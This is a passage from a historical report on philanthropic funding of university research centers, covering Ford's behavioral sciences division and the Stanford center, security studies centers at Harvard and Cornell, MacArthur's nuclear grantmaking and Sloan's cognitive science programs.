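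The board soon settled on a different mix of fellows. Stanton told the Columbia University Libraries interviewer that a third were to be leaders in their subjects, a third nearly ready to head departments, and only a third new PhDs. Ralph Tyler, an education expert from the University of Chicago, became director and began looking for candidates.

The board did not want the center on a university campus, because other universities might refuse to lend their best professors to a rival that could hire them. It looked between Boston and Washington for a place that could house fifty fellows, but the places it found were defunct country clubs. A country club south of San Francisco looked better, but the city would have had to change its rules to allow a research center there. The search committee sent Stanton a report on December 22, 1953, according to the Online Archive of California's *Center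 for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences Records, 1952-2005*. By April 1954 Tyler had his first 35 fellows for the fall but could not tell them where they would live.

The center was built on university land after all, on a hill well above the Stanford campus. The site had several houses from around the 1890s. William Wurster, an architect and dean at Berkeley, said he could replace them in time if the board decided at once, and he designed one-story redwood buildings that left the trees standing. According to Stanton's account in Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006), under the lease Stanford provided the land and would take over the property after ten years, when the center would begin to pay rent. The center opened that September.

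The center's fellows had a year without classes, faculty committees or assigned projects. Stanton remembered Gaither calling the center the most successful thing Ford had ever done, because it had brought nothing but good will. Berelson was disappointed because he had wanted a "seminal spearhead of new developments" and thought that Tyler had turned it into "a kind of retreat". Both could be right, since Gaither was talking about the center's reputation and Berelson about its effect on the field. Some fellows collaborated, but this depended on who happened to meet. The economist Kenneth Boulding and the political theorist Eugene Burdick, both early fellows, reported that working with people from other disciplines was one of the main attractions.

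A year of free time was also a weak remedy for the shortage of trained researchers that the planning group had identified. It might help a professor finish a book, but it didn't add any researchers, and only a minority of the places were for people early in their careers. Ford's foreign area fellowships addressed a similar shortage much more directly.

The center outlived Berelson's division because Ford gave it an endowment. According to Ford's 1957 annual report, the original six-year commitment of $3.5 million had grown to $10.35 million to create and endow the center. That was about a quarter of the division's total spending if the division spent $42 million, or more than two-fifths if it spent $24 million. The endowment also meant that Ford could not insist on the spearhead Berelson had wanted.

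The center later conceded much of his complaint. In a statement about a new Ford grant, CASBS (2017) described past collaborations as "more a side effect of the fellowship program" than the result of deliberate effort. Margaret Levi, who became director in 2014, gave long-term group projects equal standing with the fellowships. Ford contributed $450,000 for one year and might fund two more. The center is still running, and its *Facts at a Glance* lists 2,575 fellows and 30 Nobel prizes. This tally is open to the same objection as the prizes of Rose's fellows.

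### Too risky for the trustees, too orthodox for Margaret Mead

Berelson's division depended heavily on Gaither, who became president of the foundation in 1953. Berelson said Gaither had "protected" and "nurtured" it, and doubted it would have started without him. McPeak, another early supporter, began supervising the division in 1953.

The program came under political attack despite its new name, which Marquis had chosen in the hope of avoiding such trouble. In 1954 a House committee held hearings on the political activities of tax-exempt foundations. Berelson appeared in the record as one of Ford's "dubious staff" because he had once sat on a committee at Chicago that welcomed Hewlett Johnson, an English clergyman known as the Red Dean of Canterbury. Other conservatives complained that the program's claim to objectivity made it amoral.

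Many of the trustees were also uneasy. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they saw the program as soft and unscientific at best, and at worst as the riskiest thing Ford did. Berelson held a conference on school desegregation but could not turn it into a program the trustees would accept. His proposals for research on race in the South and on Indigenous peoples were also too controversial.

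Gaither stepped down as president in 1956, and the foundation closed the division in 1957, soon after Henry Heald succeeded him. Berelson said he did not know exactly why. He repeated a rumor that the trustees had made the closure Heald's "price of admission", which fits the timing but is secondhand. In his final report he also blamed the program itself for pressing universities to start things they had not asked for, refusing to give departments money to spend as they liked, and seeming to some people to have a "line". The historian Mark Solovey doubts how much Gaither could still protect the program by the mid-1950s, so it may have been in trouble before he left.

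That spring, with little time left, Berelson drew up a list of leading anthropologists who might receive large fellowships lasting several years. He asked for the opinion of Margaret Mead, a curator at the American Museum of Natural History and the best-known anthropologist in the country. Mead was also one of his grantees. In 1956 Ford had given her money for assistants, transcription, film prints and preparing manuscripts. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits the grant with helping her finish a book on Manus, an island society north of New Guinea, and return to her earlier research on Bali. The Manus book came out in 1956, so Ford can have paid for little more than its last stages.

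In a blunt reply dated April 10, 1957, Mead wrote that nobody on the list was "an outright menace", but that she did not expect them to do pathbreaking work. She thought Berelson had relied on "orthodox forms of employment" and so had overlooked people outside the leading university departments. She sent him two lists of her own, one of researchers who worked across disciplines, including the psychologist Erik Erikson and the folk-music scholar Alan Lomax, and one of able younger people who had not yet published much.

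Mead was not neutral, since the people she suggested included her former husband, Gregory Bateson, and Rhoda Métraux, with whom she lived and worked. Still, her main criticism was fair, because a foundation that wants to change a field gains little by giving more money to people whose universities already support them well. Berelson replied that some of her names were already on his lists for other disciplines, and that candidates within recognized subjects were easier to handle. This was an odd argument from the director of a program meant to break down the divisions between those subjects. His final list did include a few unconventional researchers and at least one woman.

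Her complaint is compatible with the trustees', because she objected to the people Berelson chose and they objected to the subjects he wanted studied. He may have found established professors easier to defend to a nervous board, but their reputations could not make research on segregation acceptable to trustees who did not want to fund it.

Berelson never got to use Mead's advice on any scale. He spent his last months at Ford arranging terminal grants, which would support existing work for a few more years. They were the largest set of grants he had handled in one year.

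### Political science at Berkeley and Stanford

Berelson's staff largely ignored political science, but Hauptmann argues in *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012) that Ford encouraged behavioralism when the movement "had few adherents" in the discipline. Before the war, most American political scientists studied constitutions, laws and the history of governments. Behavioralists wanted to study voters, parties and interest groups instead, preferably through surveys that could reveal general patterns. The movement peaked in the early 1960s.

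Large grants to political scientists were rare, so she looks for indirect effects. Berkeley was one of the 13 universities that received an unsolicited grant in 1950, but it left its $300,000 untouched. In October 1954 Kerr, by then Berkeley's chancellor and a director of the Stanford center, warned the university's president that Berelson was about to report on how universities had used the grants. Berelson had told him it would be embarrassing to admit that the money was still there. Berkeley began to spend it in 1958, the year after Berelson's division closed. Most of the money went to a center for survey research and another for social science theory, both inside an interdisciplinary institute. Ford had meanwhile added a final grant of $75,000, on condition that Berkeley contribute $50,000.

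The institute could now make small research grants to professors across the social sciences. That June an administrator reminded its director, the sociologist Herbert Blumer, that Ford would want reports and that he should be ready to justify calling each project "behavioral". In 1960 Blumer asked the heads of eight Berkeley research centers whether they should try to influence whom departments hired. The next year the chairman of political science tried to get a share of the grant money for his department, and the institute's advisory committee resisted.

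These letters show how a grant can shift power inside a university. The institute could offer faculty research money and time off from teaching, which a department rarely could, although the institute's director had to satisfy a distant funder. But the letters do not show that anyone at Berkeley changed methods because of the institute, and Hauptmann says she cannot prove that it advanced behavioralism there. Behavioralism was also nearing its peak by the time Berkeley began to spend the money, so the grant could have strengthened the movement but can hardly have started it.

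Hauptmann's stronger evidence comes from the historian Rebecca Lowen's work on Stanford, where administrators used Ford money to recruit behavioral researchers. When the political science department's theorist died in 1957, the department proposed one traditional scholar, Mulford Sibley, and one behavioralist, Heinz Eulau. The provost, Frederick Terman, started his own search for a prominent behavioralist. Stanford hired both of the department's candidates, who arrived in 1958. But Terman regarded Sibley, a pacifist who campaigned for a nuclear test ban, as unlikely to bring in grants, and Sibley did not stay long. In 1963 and 1964 Stanford hired Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, two leading behavioralists. Lowen believes the department would have remained more mixed if its own members had controlled hiring.

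Here, at least, the records show that administrators and professors wanted different things and that money influenced the outcome. They show less about Ford in particular, since Terman wanted professors who could win grants from any source. Hauptmann lists Rockefeller, Carnegie, the Russell Sage Foundation and several federal agencies as other patrons interested in the same work. Carnegie was paying for summer workshops on survey research and elections in the same years, and some political scientists had been studying political behavior since the 1920s. Without Ford, the movement would probably still have grown, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer research centers outside departments' control.

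## Foundation-funded centers for international security, 1970s to 2020s

While Ford was withdrawing from area studies in the 1970s, it began funding university centers on international security. It wanted them to train people who understood nuclear weapons and could give governments independent advice on limiting them. Of the three foundations' projects, these centers are the closest precedent for a modern technology policy center, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

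Money for American university research on security came in four phases. Until the 1960s, some of it came secretly from the government, as it did in Soviet studies. In the 1970s and 1980s, Ford, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation became the main patrons. Most large foundations lost interest when the Cold War ended. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, new money came from the Pentagon, and later from donors who opposed America's long wars. The phases overlap, since Ford was already paying for an arms control study group at Harvard and MIT in the early 1960s, and MacArthur kept funding the subject through the 1990s.

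### Ford's grants of 1973

McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that nobody was training replacements for the experts on arms control, most of whom had learned the subject during and just after the Second World War. According to a story still told at Harvard, the two men sketched the idea of university centers on a napkin, over a pitcher of martinis, at a summer meeting in Aspen. Steven Miller, who has worked at the Harvard center for decades and collected documents on its origins, says the story might be true, but he is more certain that Bundy made the program a personal priority and avoided the foundation's usual procedures.

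In March 1973 Ford's trustees appropriated $4.5 million on the advice of consultants Bundy had assembled. The first grants went to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and a graduate institute in Geneva. Harvard, where Bundy had been a dean, received $3 million of the total. Harvard professors with connections at Ford did not have to spend much time on proposals. The program therefore started quickly, but people outside Bundy's circle had little chance to suggest a different plan.

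### Harvard

Doty's program supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 in its second. It had more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter century. In 1977 Ford gave another $4 million to enlarge the program and endow it permanently. The program became the Center for Science and International Affairs, the first of six research centers planned for Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. It also published a quarterly journal, *International Security*, which Doty edited.

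Associate dean Ira Jackson told student reporter Michael Kendall in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* that the center would no longer have to do "job shop" studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. He was too optimistic about the grants. Even if the whole $4 million had gone into the endowment, spending 5 percent a year would have provided $200,000, which was not enough for a staff and dozens of fellows. In the mid-1980s the center took money for its journal from the first round of MacArthur's $25 million security program. An assistant director said this would keep up the journal's quality without draining the endowment (The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*).

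The center also widened its subject, adding programs on the environment and on science policy in 1990. This gave it more possible donors than a center devoted to nuclear weapons would have had. By 1997, when Robert and Renée Belfer gave it a new endowment and their name, well over 100 people worked there or had close ties to it.

Its best-known alumnus in government is Ashton Carter, who directed the center from 1990 to 1993, left for four years in government and became secretary of defense in 2015. Other alumni took senior security posts after 2001 or worked for the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. The Belfer Center's *Our History* counts more than 1,400 faculty, students and staff as alumni, but the center does not say how many of them worked in government. A prestigious center also attracts ambitious people who might have reached high office without it.

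### Cornell

Cornell already had a Peace Studies Program when Ford's money arrived. Franklin Long, a chemist and former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had founded it in 1970. In its first project, physicists and political scientists used public sources to study civilian casualties of the American air war in Indochina. The researchers opposed the war, but American military academies later assigned the resulting book to their students.

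Ford gave Cornell $400,000 over five years. In 1978 it offered another $500,000 as an endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000. Cornell also had to promise the program another $30,000 a year, rising over time. At a 5 percent payout, the $750,000 endowment would have produced $37,500 a year, so the promised payments would have nearly doubled that income.

According to the program's members, Cornell never made the payments. Judith Reppy, one of its faculty, found the commitment in the early 1980s, and a vice president warned in a 1983 memo that the university might be delinquent on a related promise to raise more endowment. The program was still asking for the money in 2016. Ford had foreseen that Cornell might lose interest and put the terms in writing, but by then Ford worked on other subjects, and probably few of its staff remembered the agreement.

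| | Harvard | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Program founded | 1973 | 1970 |
| First Ford grant (1973) | $3 million | $400,000 over five years |
| Second Ford grant | $4 million for growth and endowment (1977) | $500,000 for endowment, matched by $250,000 from Cornell (1978) |
| MacArthur | About $20.4 million for work on nuclear policy, 1987–2021 | Fellowships, workshops and publications for about 25 years |
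| Later private money | Belfer endowment (1997), Charles Koch Foundation grant (2017) | The program declined to seek Koch money |

Cornell was known for critics of the arms race, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, and produced no secretaries of defense. In the 1980s physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on it. The independent expertise that Ford had funded at Harvard often led to government jobs, while at Cornell it more often led to public opposition.

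### MacArthur's fellowships

MacArthur started its program in 1984, when U.S.-Soviet tension was high and few young people were entering the field, which many had avoided after the Vietnam War. Kennette Benedict, who later ran the program, recalls in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) that Jerome Wiesner, a board member, hoped graduate students and postdoctoral fellows would ask established scholars "rude questions". The foundation paid for fellowships at major universities, for scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and for individual projects by journalists, activists and independent analysts.

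The first director, Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave away $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, an average of about $200,000 each. This approach was much broader than Ford's and brought in anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars, but much of the support was temporary. Even long-established centers had to keep reapplying. Between 2011 and 2013, for example, MacArthur gave Stanford's center $2 million, Princeton's program $1.8 million and King's College London $1.65 million to train nuclear experts (MacArthur Foundation's *Enhancing Nuclear Security*).

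Benedict says that MacArthur gave the Harvard center "some of the first funding" in 1984, but Ford had already been funding it for eleven years.

### Who deserves credit for Nunn-Lugar?

The centers' strongest claim to have changed policy is the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. It began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, with a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that authorized $400 million to help destroy and secure Soviet weapons of mass destruction. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, traces the idea to a team at Harvard and Stanford in 1990 and 1991, led by Carter and by William Perry, another future secretary of defense. Most of the team's money came from the Carnegie Corporation, which had set up its Avoiding Nuclear War program partly to revive the study of international security (Carnegie Corporation of New York 2012).

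The historian Benjamin Soskis reviewed the literature on the Nunn-Lugar Act for Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study by a task force funded by Carnegie and MacArthur, "played a significant role in convincing" Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and their colleagues that the danger was urgent. Carl Robichaud, a Carnegie grant officer, told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that the Nunn-Lugar program was one of several advances in nuclear policy in which philanthropy had been influential.

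Robichaud worked for the main funder, and other participants also have an interest in claiming credit. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997* called the center's work "a material contribution" to the law, but the center's later history calls the law "a direct result of our work". Benedict remembers MacArthur-funded experts discussing the idea with the senators at a gathering around 1992. The law had passed by then, so either the date is wrong or they were discussing what to do next.

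Still, the case for the centers is fairly good. Congress had little time to act, and Carter and Perry had a plan ready. Ford could not have foreseen this in 1973, but it had paid to maintain a group of experts, and eighteen years later the government needed them. Anyone evaluating the Harvard center in, say, 1985 would have missed most of that value.

Philanthropy's influence on nuclear policy as a whole is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving commissioned the historian Paul Rubinson to write a case study of philanthropy's role in nonproliferation and threat reduction, and a separate literature review of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had discussed disarmament since 1957. According to Coefficient Giving's summary of the Pugwash review, he found that philanthropic funders were the conferences' main backers and that the meetings "likely contributed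 significantly" to international cooperation and eventually to disarmament. "Likely" seems right, because governments negotiated the treaties and had their own reasons to sign them. Coefficient Giving also describes the subjects it gave its historians as "major philanthropic success stories", so these studies cannot show how often such grants fail.

Michal Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, is more doubtful. He and a colleague interviewed more than 40 academics, activists and funders, with a grant from Carnegie, and he calls the evidence for foundations' success "often fragmentary". His answer to whether this work has directly reduced the risk of nuclear use this century is "not really", though he thinks it has built networks and brought new people into the debate. The American funders interviewed were frustrated at failing to shift policy but pleased with the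 partnerships they had created.

### New patrons after 2001

After the Cold War, Ford turned to social justice and education in the United States. Onderco reports that Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation saw few remaining ways for grants to change nuclear policy. The peace research institutes that opened in Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and other European cities in the 1960s generally had steadier funding and kept operating.

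The Pentagon's Minerva program, which began in 2008, gave American social scientists about $15 million to $20 million in a typical year. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant and declassified military data to study airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. He found that insurgents attacked more often, and killed more people, around the places airstrikes had hit. After one briefing, some listeners pointed out that such predictable attacks would help the Air Force find targets, and asked him to run the analysis in nearly real time. He refused. The Pentagon had not suppressed his findings, but a scholar who depended on its data would have found the request hard to turn down.

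Foundations set up by Charles and David Koch, libertarian businessmen who distrusted foreign wars, spent about $25 million on university security centers between 2015 and 2019. In 2017 Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million to mentor young foreign policy scholars, of which MIT received $1,846,200 (MIT News' *MIT School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences and Harvard Kennedy School*). At Cornell, Reppy objected to approaching the Kochs, and the steering committee agreed with her because it disapproved of how the Kochs made their money and feared that funding would come with political conditions. Miller defended Harvard's decision by arguing that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars.

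### MacArthur leaves

In 2015 MacArthur replaced its many small grants for security research with a "Big Bet" on nuclear policy, which cost $100 million over about five years. The foundation had already spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades. Evaluators concluded that international controls on nuclear weapons were considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, and saw no clear path from the grants to the promised results. Early in 2021 MacArthur announced it would leave the field. It planned about $30 million in final grants through 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

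Onderco attributes the exit to the lack of measurable progress. BJS, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, blames internal politics and changing priorities but gives no evidence. If the evaluation did lead to the exit, it was a poor test of the grants, since arms control weakened largely because of government actions and might have weakened further without the grants.

The loss was large because few other funders remained. Joan Rohlfing, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cited MacArthur's estimate that it supplied about 45 percent of philanthropic money for nuclear groups. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts the share at nearly 60 percent. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, estimates that the exit cut annual funding by 40 percent, from $50 million to $30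 million. He warned that people who had spent decades in the field would no longer find jobs. Russia invaded Ukraine about a year after the announcement, and Benedict found her students more interested in nuclear weapons than students had been for 25 or 30 years.

Harvard's center was well protected as MacArthur wound down its program. In 2022, the foundation chose a project there to lead a new research network on nuclear deterrence. Fellows and junior researchers elsewhere were more exposed, because term grants paid for most of their jobs.

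A center can also survive but lose its expertise. At a meeting of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in December 2025, security scholars described a shortage of specialists that had begun long before MacArthur left. By the early 2000s, people and courses had shifted from nuclear strategy to terrorism, and too few nuclear specialists remained when nuclear weapons became central to world politics again (Peach and Poulin 2026, *The Future of Security Studies*). The participants wanted more money for their own field, but they could point to specific losses. The Stanton Foundation, another important funder, had closed, and the government had ended Minerva earlier that year. They were especially worried about postdoctoral posts, where young scholars learn to connect research with policy. When the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers recently offered $5.4 million in grants, 500 applicants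 competed for 12 awards.

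## Sloan's programs in cognitive science, neuroscience and industry studies, 1970s to 2000s

MacArthur funded nuclear security for almost forty years before leaving the field. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation usually moved on much sooner, supporting university work on a subject for a limited period and then turning to another. By 1976 it had just completed a program in neuroscience, and its officers chose cognitive science next because they wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind.

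### The study of the mind before Sloan

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers, anthropologists and neuroscientists. Most of its early practitioners assumed that thinking depends on representations of things in the world and on procedures that operate on those representations. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, describe a 1960s computer program that worked this way. It stored the statements that a pencil was in a desk and that the desk was at home. When a user asked where the pencil was, the program could combine the two statements to work out the answer.

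Under the influence of behaviorism, American experimental psychologists had avoided such ideas for decades and studied only observable behavior. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) recalls that as a graduate student at Harvard in the early 1940s he learned to translate his ideas into behaviorist jargon. He dates the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, and Noam Chomsky treated grammar as a set of rules for generating sentences. Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Few people can remember the digits 149217761860, for example, but anyone who sees them as 1492, 1776 and 1860 has only three things to remember. The speakers came from different disciplines, but they all described mental work as information processing.

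In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. The Carnegie Corporation gave them a grant, and McGeorge Bundy, then a Harvard dean, found them space. The center brought young graduates together with senior scholars such as Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Miller considers the center a success because the graduates became important psychologists who were not afraid of words like "mind" and "memory".

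Other groups formed at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). A 1967 textbook gave cognitive psychology its name, and by 1970 the subject had a journal. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, the term "cognitive science" first appeared in print in two books published in 1975. Sloan therefore entered the field after the main intellectual change, much as Weaver had taken up an idea that biologists were already promoting.

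### How Sloan chose its field

Two Sloan vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, picked the name "cognitive science" from several that researchers were already using, so Sloan had less need to explain the term than Ford had with "behavioral sciences".

The program could easily have been about artificial intelligence instead. Miller heard about it in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a Sloan staff member who had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT. As Miller remembers it, Klivington was considering recommending that Sloan invest in artificial intelligence. Miller "shamelessly" replied that the money would all be spent on computers and that artificial intelligence was only part of a larger movement, and he named six disciplines. Some people were complaining at the time that Sloan had become part of MIT's endowment, so the foundation welcomed an argument for spreading its grants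 more widely.

Miller, who had won the argument, told this story a quarter of a century later. But it doesn't flatter anyone much, which makes it easier to believe. The program was broad partly because one adviser lobbied for it and partly because the foundation was embarrassed about its favorite university.

### The report of 1978

Sloan assembled a committee from the six disciplines to describe the state of the field and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Miller recalls that all the members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, they became unwilling to judge work outside their own disciplines. Each member therefore summarized their own field, and Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker patched the summaries together. A second committee reviewed the report and Sloan accepted it, but it remained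 unpublished.

Its only figure became one of the best-known images in the field. It shows the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with a line between two disciplines if researchers were already combining their tools in a well-defined area. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, for example, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience. The figure has lines for eleven of the fifteen possible pairs. Miller regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three as peripheral.

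The report supports two different ambitions. The hexagon has nothing in the middle, which could suggest a plan for more work between pairs of disciplines. But the authors also wrote that researchers in the field shared one goal, which was to find out how the mind represents information and computes with it, and how the brain makes this possible. That sounds more like a plan for a single science. In 2019, cognitive scientists were still arguing about which of these the founders had intended.

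### What the grants paid for

Sloan gave money to several universities on condition that they use it to promote communication between disciplines. Miller doesn't give the total cost or name most of the recipients. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, the foundation led the creation of interdisciplinary centers at selected universities. Sloan's grant to UCSD led to a 1979 conference at La Jolla, which the organizers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. A Sloan grant also covered part of the cost of the society's 1981 meeting at Berkeley (Cognitive Science Society, 1981).

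Sloan contributed less to the field's journal and society than these dates might suggest. Gentner (2019) writes in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* that four researchers founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, before Miller's committee had reported. Two worked in artificial intelligence, and two were psychologists who leaned towards it. Three of the four incorporated the society in 1979, and it took over the journal the next year. Sloan's money probably helped the society attract members, but the researchers had started organizing without it.

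Probably the most important development at UCSD in these years was research on artificial neural networks, which the 1978 report had not anticipated. These systems learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, whereas most early cognitive scientists had assumed that the mind follows rules for handling symbols. In June 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, both visiting scholars, organized a small meeting at UCSD on neural networks for neuroscientists, psychologists, mathematicians, electrical engineers and researchers in artificial intelligence. A group at UCSD then developed the approach, and in 1986 its members published backpropagation, a procedure for training networks with several layers.

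Abrahamsen and Bechtel call the meeting a turning point but do not credit Sloan with it. The foundation can reasonably claim to have supported the kind of place where such a meeting could happen, but not to have foreseen its results.

Miller himself makes modest claims for the program. He says that many scholars became familiar with work in other disciplines and more tolerant of it, and that interdisciplinary seminars flourished for several years. Sloan did not follow up the program. Miller adds that some veterans doubt whether it succeeded, or whether anything exists that deserves to be called cognitive science.

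### Did the disciplines merge?

In 2019 Rafael Núñez and five colleagues tried to settle the question with data in "What happened to cognitive science?". *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) summarizes their four indicators, two from publications and two from universities. Núñez and his colleagues looked at the affiliations and citations in more than 1,000 articles from *Cognitive Science* and at what universities taught under the field's name. Psychology dominated both the affiliations and the citations, and the degree programs had no common curriculum.

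Núñez and his colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed "to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field" (quoted in Cooper 2019, *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*). They distinguish multidisciplinary work, in which several disciplines study the same subject side by side, from interdisciplinary work, in which the disciplines develop shared theories and methods. By their account, cognitive science began as multidisciplinary and remained so.

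Psychology is now the largest part of the field in other counts too, but its share varies between them. Gentner looked at the authors in the journal's first two issues of each decade. Cooper used the fields authors listed when submitting papers, and *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* did the same for a single year. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* reports the departments of published authors.

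| Source | What it measures | Period | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner | Authors in two issues | 1978 | About 25% |
| Gentner | Authors in two issues | 2008 | Over 50% |
| *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* | Submissions | 2005 | 51% |
| Cooper, cited by Gentner | Submissions | 2002–2006 | 78.0% |
| Cooper, cited by Gentner | Submissions | 2015–2019 | 70.7% |
| *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* | Published authors | 2012–2022 | Over 50% |

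The shares from the two counts of submissions differ by 27 percentage points for overlapping years, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies a paper. Cooper's percentages for all fields also add up to more than 100, presumably because many papers belong to more than one field.

The decline of computer science is more striking. In the journal's first volume, nine of the fifteen articles had authors in computer science. In Cooper's figures, artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25.3 percent of submissions in 2002–2006 to 11.6 percent in 2015–2019. Gentner attributes the decline to many artificial intelligence researchers now working in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about how minds work.

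*Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the article, several of which held that the field was in good health. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, wrote that it was thriving in both research and education and that the critics had used the wrong criteria. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, argued that it still had a coherent subject: what minds are, where they come from and how they work. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* conceded more, describing the field as "alive and well" but on a path its founders had not expected. These replies do not refute the main finding, because a field can thrive without its disciplines merging.

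Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like*, challenged part of the evidence, finding flaws in the study's cluster analysis (a statistical method that groups items by similarity). He also doubted that cognitive scientists should want a uniform field.

Gentner accepted that no unified theory had emerged, but denied that anyone had promised one. When she asked two of the founders, Donald Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins said that he and his colleagues had just wanted a journal about the theoretical connections between artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics.

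This testimony is useful, but both men were recalling their intentions after forty years and had just received the critical article. Miller, by contrast, wrote in 2003 of "the original dream of a unified science" and admitted that it still appealed to him. So the journal's founders seem to have wanted better conversation between a few disciplines, while Miller, who persuaded Sloan, had hoped for a single science. Núñez and his colleagues judged the whole field by a standard close to Miller's hope.

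Their data are a harsh test of Sloan's grants, which required only communication between disciplines. A journal's authors are an imperfect measure of that communication, because researchers in successful hybrid fields tend to leave. Once those who combine psychology with neuroscience have their own journal, they have less reason to publish in *Cognitive Science*, and its remaining authors look less varied. Still, the figures suggest that the balance Miller's committee drew in 1978 did not last. A few years of grants could bring computer scientists to the same seminars as psychologists, but could not give them a lasting reason to keep attending.

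### The McDonnell-Pew program

One of Sloan's smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school in New York. Miller says the grant enabled Gazzaniga to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities such as memory and attention. The new field was one link in the hexagon, connecting psychology and neuroscience. In the late 1980s two other foundations decided to fund the field on a much larger scale.

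John Bruer, who became president of the James S. McDonnell Foundation in 1986, had known Miller since the 1970s, when Bruer was a graduate student in philosophy. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*, Bruer recalls asking Miller to help plan a program. Miller chaired a group of advisers, which recommended a summer institute and five study panels, on memory, emotion, attention, action and higher cognitive skills. Each panel was to bring neuroscientists and psychologists together and outline research that the foundation might support. Sloan's committee had met once, whereas the McDonnell Foundation took eighteen months to arrive at guidelines and a partner, the Pew Charitable Trusts.

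The two foundations committed $12 million for the first three years. They planned to give six institutions $1.2 million each, according to Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. That would leave $4.8 million for other purposes. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that a primary goal was to support exceptional postdoctoral work that had little chance of funding elsewhere.

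Pennisi lists thirteen competitors for the six large grants, including Harvard, Oxford, Iowa, Oregon and a consortium in San Diego. If all thirteen stayed in the competition, seven lost. They would be a better comparison group than the applicants Weaver turned down, because they all wanted to do the same work at the same time and had presented plans for it.

Cognitive neuroscience acquired lasting institutions. William Hirst, who was a postdoctoral fellow with Miller, credits Miller and Gazzaniga with establishing the summer institute, the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Bruer, who funded the program, thinks it "played a significant role" in advancing the research. Both Hirst and Bruer were writing in memory of a friend.

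The hybrid also had advantages that the wider field lacked. Psychologists had experiments that separated one mental ability from another, and neuroscientists were learning to make images of the working brain. Each group needed the other's methods, and neither had a comparable need for anthropologists. Brain imaging would probably have drawn the two groups together in any case.

Miller's role resembles Philip Mosely's in Soviet studies. Miller directed a Carnegie-funded center, persuaded Sloan to widen its program, helped write the report that justified it, and then chaired the McDonnell-Pew program from Princeton. By most accounts he was open to other people's ideas, but three funders in thirty years relied on his judgment of what the study of the mind needed, so their decisions were far from independent.

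### Physicists and mathematicians in neuroscience

In the 1990s Sloan returned to neuroscience by funding university centers for theoretical neurobiology, which brought physicists and mathematicians into the field, as Weaver had brought physicists into biology. Sloan's new direct grants in the subject were soon very small. Its *1999 Annual Report* lists two grants of $30,000 each, for a workshop at Caltech and a conference at MIT. Its *2004 Annual Report* lists one of $16,000, for a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The centers may still have been spending earlier awards, but Sloan was not starting new centers.

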